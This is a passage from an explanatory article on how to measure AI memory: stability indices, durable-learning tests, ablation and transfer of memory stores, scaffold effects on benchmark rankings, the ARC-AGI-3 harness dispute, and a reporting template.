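Reynolds proposes an index of whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. The tester scores all ten abilities, then scores them again after each of *n* changes, such as a delay, a smaller context window or rephrased questions. If *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the original ten scores and those after change *j*, the index is

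pCSI = ½ [1 + tanh((1/*n*) Σⱼ artanh *r*ⱼ)].

Artanh converts the correlations to a scale on which averaging them is statistically sound, and tanh converts the average back. An index of 1 means the pattern is intact, 0.5 means the old and new scores are unrelated, and 0 means the pattern has reversed. If every score halves, the index stays at 1, so Reynolds also requires testers to report how far the average score fell.

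The index detects lost storage poorly. Reynolds gives a sample profile in which storage scores 45 and the other abilities score between 50 and 90. If removing a store cut storage to 0 and changed nothing else, the index would be 0.95, well above the 0.85 that he considers robust. The pattern would hardly change because storage was already the weakest ability. If storage had started at 85, the index would fall to 0.57, still above 0.5, the threshold below which he diagnoses a replacement.

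### Teaching something and testing it days later

The durable-learning index measures storage directly. Before the test, the tester publishes a list of facts, procedures and concepts to teach. The system learns each item and takes a test on it immediately. It takes the test again after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a fresh session with no tools and nothing carried over. If *s*ₜ,₀ is the immediate score on item *t* and *s*ₜ,δ is the score after delay *δ*, then

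dCSI = average over all items and delays of min(1, *s*ₜ,δ / *s*ₜ,₀).

A system that scored 0.9 immediately and 0.72, 0.45 and 0.27 later would have kept 80%, 50% and 30% of its initial score, giving it an index of 0.53 on that item.

Reynolds leaves out items with a "baseline accuracy" below 0.1 or above 0.95, but doesn't make clear whether the baseline is measured before or after teaching. A current model would get an invented phone number wrong before teaching and almost certainly right just afterward, so the rule would exclude the number either way. Applying the upper limit before teaching and the lower limit afterward would fix this.

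Guessing can also inflate the index. On yes-or-no questions, a system that scored 0.9 at first and then forgot everything would still get half right by guessing, which gives an index of 0.56. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) suggests presenting two versions of the material that differ only in the fact being tested, and giving credit only if the system's answer changes to match.

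*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows how much this kind of control matters. Agents attempted 97 banking tasks four times each. When Claude Sonnet 5 had a store of lessons from earlier attempts, it repeated a success on the next attempt 83% of the time. With no memory between attempts, it still did so 70% of the time because it could solve the same task again.

Reynolds's ban on tools has the same effect as Hendrycks and colleagues' testing note, so a tester who wants to measure a store's contribution would have to run the protocol twice, with and without it.

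### Storage at 7%

Reynolds also objects to giving all ten abilities equal weight. He proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it tracks general intelligence in people and partly by whether other abilities depend on it. His example gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, visual and auditory processing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

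It is odd that storage counts for less than hearing, because Reynolds argues that a system that retains nothing is missing something "constitutive" of intelligence. Storage counts for less partly because he also scores it separately from retrieval, and the two together get 14%. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to about 64, and full marks for storage would add only 7 points.

The stability indices penalize missing storage much more. Reynolds takes the geometric mean of the two indices above and a third, which measures how well a system corrects its errors over repeated attempts. A system that scored nothing for durable learning and 0.9 on the other two would have a combined score of about 0.01.

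### Removing memory from real agents

Reynolds reports no results from real systems, but others have since removed memory from working agents. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft with a store of past images, notes and procedures. On a long task with 24 milestones, it reached 16.0 on average with the store and 6.3 without persistent memory. In an electronics design program, its average score was 0.440 with the store and 0.267 without. The model can evidently do part of each task using only its weights and the current context window.

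Removing one part of a store shows which records matter. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a store from original conversations and topic documents that the model writes about them. The system scored 89.0% on LoCoMo with both, 86.0% without the topic documents and 80.3% without the original conversations. *RecMem* (2026) found a larger gap in a different system, whose score fell from 81.1 to 79.9 without its summaries of events and to 51.9 without the original records.

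A part of a store may be useful even if removing it makes no difference in one test. Fu and colleagues' store has a short file of lasting preferences and standing instructions, which the model receives at the start of every question. Ana's sign-off would belong in that file. Removing the file left the overall score unchanged at 89.0%, but LoCoMo has no category of questions about preferences.

The losses from removing each part of a memory separately also don't have to add up to the loss from removing all of it. In Su and colleagues' Minecraft task, GPT-6 Astra lost 6.3 milestones without stored images, 6.7 without the searchable index and 7.0 without the step that turns experience into general notes. These losses total 20, but it lost only 9.7 without the entire memory. The parts depend on one another, so removing one also reduces what the others contribute.

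Removing a component can also understate its contribution when another component duplicates it. If a phone number is in both a saved note and a searchable transcript, removing either one may not lower the score, and a careless tester would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value accounts for duplication by averaging what a component adds to the score over every order in which the components could be added. If either copy alone gives a full score, each gets half the credit.

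*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated Shapley values by testing all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model. On one set of questions, tool use raised accuracy by 0.177 on average, while memory lowered it by 0.016, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. On a set of math problems, memory raised accuracy by 0.015. Neither set tests recall from earlier sessions, so the results provide little evidence about how much memory helps on tasks that need it.

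Even a large drop doesn't show which record the system used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) notes that removing a component can show that a whole design is useful, but that crediting the result to a particular stored fact takes further controls. One control is to replace the record instead of deleting it, as *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) did with two robot control systems. The robot still succeeded in 95 of 96 runs when its own history was reloaded, so replacement itself did almost no harm. Loading the history of a run with the opposite target sent the robot toward that target.

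A tester can also delete a single entry. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let agents explore a simulated island for thirty hours and keep notes. Deleting the description of a technique from an agent's notes made it worse at the task that needed the technique, while deleting a false belief improved performance.

### Moving a store to another model

If a second model can use the same store equally well, much of the performance must come from the store. Fu and colleagues had three models each build a store from LoCoMo, then had four models answer questions using each store. All twelve combinations of store and answering model scored between 90% and 93%.

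Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, did roughly the reverse, testing one answering model with six memory systems. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%. So for recalling facts from conversations, the record can matter far more than the model, at least when the models are all capable readers. Chanhnourack's results suggest that the models' reading ability does matter, since a small model did far worse than the others.

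Skills transfer less completely. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot and write lessons after each practice attempt. They then gave the finished lessons, unchanged, to other models.

| Model controlling the robot | Success without the lessons | With GPT-6 Astra's lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.8% | 81.5% |
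| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.8% | 13.1% |

Gemini gained more from the lessons than GPT-6 Astra, which wrote them, but still did worse than GPT-6 Astra did without them. The lessons left out some of GPT-6 Astra's skill. For example, GPT-6 Astra usually closes the gripper fully when lifting an object, so it never wrote this down. DeepSeek often closed the gripper only to the object's width and so didn't squeeze the object.

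Tablan and colleagues gave a weaker and a stronger model each other's stores. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's store, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. The researchers work for a company that develops the memory system. Some lessons in the stores came from correct solutions that the testers supplied after failures, so the stores held more than the models had worked out themselves.

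A transferred store can also lower a model's scores. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion weights advice distilled from a larger model's problem-solving. Its score on a programming test fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. On 500 math problems, it scored 52.2% with no memory, 50.6% with the larger model's advice and 60.0% with advice from its own attempts. The drop from 52.2% to 50.6% is only eight problems, but the model clearly did better with its own advice. The researchers attribute the weaker results to advice that reflects the habits of the model that produced it.

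Su and colleagues tested how much a record helps an agent with no experience of its own. Fresh agents had to find ore in a Minecraft world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with the earlier agent's full memory. Agents whose inherited memory stopped before the ore's discovery did no better than those with none. The successful agents used a location they hadn't learned themselves, so success with a store doesn't show that the system using the store also recorded its contents.

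### Dependence and membership

Removing a component shows how much a system depends on it, but dependence alone doesn't settle whether the component is part of the system. A person with a damaged hippocampus may be unable to recall a word list two days later, and an assistant without web search may fail a question about yesterday's news. Most people would call the web outside help, but nobody would say that about the hippocampus.

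If Ana's preferences are stored only in a per-user LoRA adapter, removing it will leave the assistant with no information about her. Reynolds's thresholds would then classify the adapter as a replacement for a missing ability, although it is the kind of memory Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building. A tester could avoid this result by removing only databases and context, but would then have decided before the test that the adapter is part of the system.

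Reynolds has a good practical reason for wanting the lower score. A separate store can fail or go offline, and he expects systems that rely on one to break suddenly in use. That is worth knowing about a product's reliability, but a fragile system can still have remembered something.

The score without a store isn't a pure measure of the model's memory either, because correct answers may come from training data, guessing or another component. In *Memory-Conditioned Tool Calling for Camera-First Visual Agents* (2026), removing an assistant's memory lowered its usefulness score only from 0.842 to 0.760, because the assistant could still see the image and use its tools. Wrong answers don't prove that the weights hold nothing, since O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that a model could no longer produce.

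Removing the store is most informative when combined with the other changes. For Ana's sign-off, a tester could run four versions of the same test, each in a new session.

| Change to the store | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Best, Ana" | The assistant can produce the sign-off |
| Delete the note | Some other closing | The answer depended on the note |
| Change the note to "Warmly, Ana" | "Warmly, Ana" | The content of the note determines the answer |
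| Give the original note to another model | "Best, Ana" | The note is enough for any model that reads it well |

These results would show that the sign-off came from the note and not from a default that happened to match. They wouldn't show who wrote the note, so the tester also needs a log of how it got there.

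## Which memory scores can be compared with each other?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark to show that a reader can't tell from the scores alone what the testers compared. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran in the same scaffold, but about two complete systems if each company built its own. In the second case, the system that scored 58 may well contain the better model.

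### What testers have to declare

Zhu and colleagues want testers to declare a candidate boundary (the boundary of the assessed system) and a condition policy for everything outside it. A tester can hold an outside factor fixed, vary it on purpose, or, when identical conditions are impossible, match it as closely as possible. For example, OpenAI and Google accept different formats for describing a tool, so a tester who gives both companies' models the same search tool may have to write two equivalent descriptions. Any other difference between the runs could explain the result as well as the difference between the models could.

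Memory needs particular care because a model never reads the stored history directly. *MedicalHarness* (2026) expresses this as

*a* ~ πₘ(· | *C*ₕ(*s*)),

where *s* is everything on record so far, *C*ₕ is the procedure that scaffold *h* uses to build the context, and *a* is the action that model *m* then produces. If two scaffolds build different contexts from the same history, the models in them are taking different tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that a comparison of models requires a shared memory policy, meaning the same rules for what the software keeps, what it retrieves, how it presents the result and whether anything carries over to the next session.

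The two declarations together give four kinds of comparison.

| Assessed system | Other conditions fixed or matched | Other conditions varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model does better with this store? | Does its lead survive a different store? |
| Whole assistant | Which assistant retains more of what users tell it? | Does its lead survive a longer gap? |

A different store belongs only in the top row. When an assistant is assessed, its store is part of the system, so replacing the store creates a new assistant and doesn't test the old one.

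Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where engineers can measure an engine on a test bench or time the whole car around a track. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the car has a better engine, and the bench result holds only for the loads the engineers applied. Similarly, testing models with a shared store shows which model did better with that store, and testing assistants with each company's own memory shows which assistant did better under the rules of that test. Neither test gives a ranking that holds under all conditions.

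### An invented example

The scores below are invented. They show two models tested on the same storage tasks, out of 10 points.

| Model | Weights alone | Same store for both | Its own company's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 8 |

All three columns can be correct. Perhaps A makes better use of the passages it receives, while B's company has built a better search. The difference between their scores on weights alone comes from a lucky guess.

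A buyer choosing between the finished assistants should prefer B's if the testers used the plan and settings the buyer would get. A company that wants to build its own assistant around the shared store should choose A.

A researcher can conclude that A does better than B with the shared store. The last column doesn't show why B's assistant wins, because both the model and the memory differ. To find out, the researcher could connect A to B's store. If A scored 9 there, it would lead with both stores, and B's store would explain B's win. If A scored 6, A would lead by 2 points with the shared store and B would lead by 2 points with its own.

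Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, measure this kind of fit with

*I* = *Q* − *Q*ₘ − *Q*ₕ + *Q*₀,

where *Q* is the score of one combination, *Q*ₘ is the model's average over all scaffolds, *Q*ₕ is the scaffold's average over all models, and *Q*₀ is the overall average. The same formula works for stores. If A scored 6 with B's store, both models would average 6.5, and A's fit with the shared store would be 7 − 6.5 − 6 + 6.5 = 1. The models would be equally good on average, and the whole difference between them would come from how well each suited a particular store. If A scored 9, the figure would be only 0.25.

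Someone tracking progress in AI needs to follow one column over time. The weights column shows that neither model can yet store anything new in its weights, while the last column shows that people can already buy assistants that remember. If B's assistant improves from 8 to 9 next year, the company may have rewritten its search software without changing the model. A chart that joined this year's weights-only score for B to next year's assistant score would show a rise from 0.1 to 9, nearly all of it from scoring the whole assistant instead of the weights alone.

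Tests and stores also change. Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same systems before and after each change. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the systems keep the same ranking, the old and new results can form one series, accompanied by the evidence for linking them. This is difficult with commercial assistants because a company can replace its memory software for everyone at once, after which outsiders can't run the old version. Testers could keep fixed versions of an open model and an open store as a reference point.

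### How much the scaffold changes a score

*Harness-Bench* gives agents 300 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and checks the files they produce. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds on the 274 tasks without images or other media. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the models and five of the scaffolds.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Goose | Nanobot |
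|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 25.9 | 34.3 |

Several pairs of models rank in a different order depending on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but trails it by 3 in OpenClaw. Qwen leads Gemma by 5.8 points in OpenCode but trails it by 26.8 in Goose, at least partly because Qwen had trouble with some scaffolds' tools. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of the ten models in every scaffold except Nanobot, where GLM-5.3-Flash beat it by 0.7 points. That gap could easily be chance, because each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once.

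Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They split the variance in scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models' averages + variance between scaffolds' averages + interaction

The interaction is the part of the variance that depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. This formula assigns about 31% of the variance in Yao and colleagues' published averages for the eight strongest models to the models, 28% to the scaffolds and 41% to the interaction. With Gemma and Qwen included, the models' share rises to 51% and the scaffolds' falls to 11%. This fits the restriction to models of similar strength, since scaffolds account for a smaller share of the variance when some models are much weaker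 than others.

The 41% also includes chance differences between single runs. Yao and colleagues tested on new tasks whether choosing the best scaffold for each model would improve on using one good scaffold for all. The average score changed by at most 0.14 points, although the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. Much of the interaction in average scores may therefore be chance, or come from poor pairings of model and scaffold that a sensible developer would avoid. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds.

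Zhang and colleagues' own examples are more dramatic. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in another scaffold, Claude Code, a gain nearly twice the range across all six models. This comparison probably overstates the general effect of scaffolds, because the six models were closely matched and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models. In another example, adding a single search component to an otherwise identical scaffold reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

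Scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents under common conditions. On another software repair test, switching from the SWE-Agent scaffold to a general-purpose one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead.

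Other comparisons differ on how much the scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports public leaderboard entries in which GPT-5 scored 33.9% on a test of command-line work with one scaffold and 49.6% with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis in which models differed more than scaffolds did. Zhu and colleagues cite General Agent Evaluation, which pairs several agent designs with several models, as an example of comparing complete systems.

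These tests measure success at work tasks, so their effect sizes don't apply to recall from earlier sessions. But model rankings can reverse in memory tests too. In Waseem and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 came last of three models without a store and second with Mem0.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 the research firm Forrester declared that AGI had arrived, citing GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* is only partly right in saying that the model's learning "needed a special memory-optimizing harness from OpenAI".

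*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, gives detailed results for two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company designed for its own models. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

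| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter greatly improved scores at every reasoning level, and it mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. There is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the rise probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

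However, Astra did not need the adapter to learn. It reached 62.7% with its own notes, in which it recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for the games. The adapter isn't very special either, since it uses settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex and that any developer can turn on. Neither run shows that Astra can remember a game in a later session, and Forrester itself notes that the learning ends with the run.

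OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in late July, about five weeks before Astra's results came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI tested, could still see recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with this harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. With those changes, it also produced a sixth as much output.

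#### What ARC Prize allows

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same prompt and allowed no custom scaffold, because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence and exclude that of the engineers who build software for a particular task. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

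According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered OpenAI's complaint by ruling out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every developer can use. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now labels the results for the two scaffolds and publishes them separately. It gives models no extra tools, such as web search or code execution, unless it says so.

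Chollet's distinction excludes some very high scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and checks the program against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this scaffold. Part of that score came from retrying any game that scored below 80 and counting the better result.

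A memory score depends on what a store contains as well as how it is designed. In a test by the software company Agno, described in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 when it started with no saved knowledge and 96.42 when it started with knowledge that GPT-5.6 had saved from earlier runs. The second score relied on another model's discoveries, so it can't be compared with the score of a system that started with no knowledge of the games.

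#### Which ARC scores match

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed the model's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's scaffold, while the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's score on the Standard harness as 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

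The comparison with Claude Opus 5 should also use the same effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model was run only at high effort because the testing period was short. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness, so its lead at that setting is about 25 points. This comparison is still approximate, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

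In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but these scores aren't directly comparable. Sol's came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, and Opus's came from a restricted set of games with the Standard harness. The scores can't easily be adjusted for these differences because nobody knows what Opus would have scored under Sol's conditions.

The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* also lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column. By November 2026, that column listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Differences between these scores may reflect the scaffolds as well as the models, so readers should check which scaffold produced each score before comparing the models.

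### Does a fixed scaffold favor some models?

OpenAI has a good case that a shared scaffold can be unfair. If one model keeps its plans in hidden reasoning and another writes them in visible notes, a scaffold that saves only the notes will harm the first model more. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. *Harness-Bench* independently supports the general objection, since no scaffold was best for all ten models.

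Zhu and colleagues accept that no reference scaffold is neutral, but they say it doesn't have to be, as long as testers describe the scaffold and limit their conclusion to it. For example, "Astra scored higher than Sol in the Standard harness" remains true even if the harness suits one of them better.

This reply shows that the comparison is valid, but it may still be of little use. If nearly everyone who uses a model retains its reasoning, a ranking without retained reasoning will help few people choose. Letting each company use its own scaffold doesn't solve the problem, because the test then compares whole systems. Putting every model into one company's product doesn't solve it either. Zhu and colleagues warn that such a test may partly measure how compatible each model is with that product. Kimi-K3's low score in Claude Code might be an example.

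A better solution is to test every model in several scaffolds and report how often the order changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend either this design or a single declared scaffold. For memory, a tester could choose two shared stores that require different skills. One could keep raw transcripts and use a fixed search program, so the models only have to read what it finds. The other could let each model write and organize its own notes. If A beats B with both, its lead is unlikely to depend on one store's design. If the order changes, the tester should report both results and name no overall winner.

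This requires more runs. *Harness-Bench* needed 20,454, even with only one attempt at each task. ARC Prize's two labeled conditions are a compromise that requires fewer runs, and they address both OpenAI's complaint and the need for a common test.

### A template for reporting memory scores

Zhu and colleagues say that any agent score should be reported with details including the system boundary, all software versions, the budget, the scoring rules and the uncertainty. A memory score also needs the starting contents of the store and a result from a run without memory. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that the claims a test can support depend on the evidence it records. For memory, that evidence should include logs as well as final answers.

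The template below is filled in for the invented assistant B.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Models, whole systems, or one system under varied conditions | Whole systems |
| Assessed system | Model, scaffold and store, with versions, settings and date | B's assistant, paid plan, default settings, 1 December 2026 |
| Memory allowed | What may carry information between sessions, and which tools are on | Saved notes and past-chat search on; web and connected apps off |
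| Division of work | What writes, searches and answers | B writes notes and answers; the company does not disclose its search software |
| Starting contents | Empty, or filled by whom | New account, empty store |
| Gap | New or same session, time and amount of text | New session after 48 hours and 100,000 tokens of chat |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, context limit and cost | Default effort, 500,000-token window, $40 a run |
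| Result | Test version, grader, number of runs, average and range | Storage tasks, human graders, five runs, 8 out of 10 (7 to 9) |
| Without memory | The same test with memory off | 0.1 out of 10 |
| Evidence | Logs that show where answers came from | Notes saved after each session |

A headline is too short to include all this, but it can name the system and the memory condition, as in "B's assistant scored 8 out of 10 with its own memory on and 0.1 with it off."
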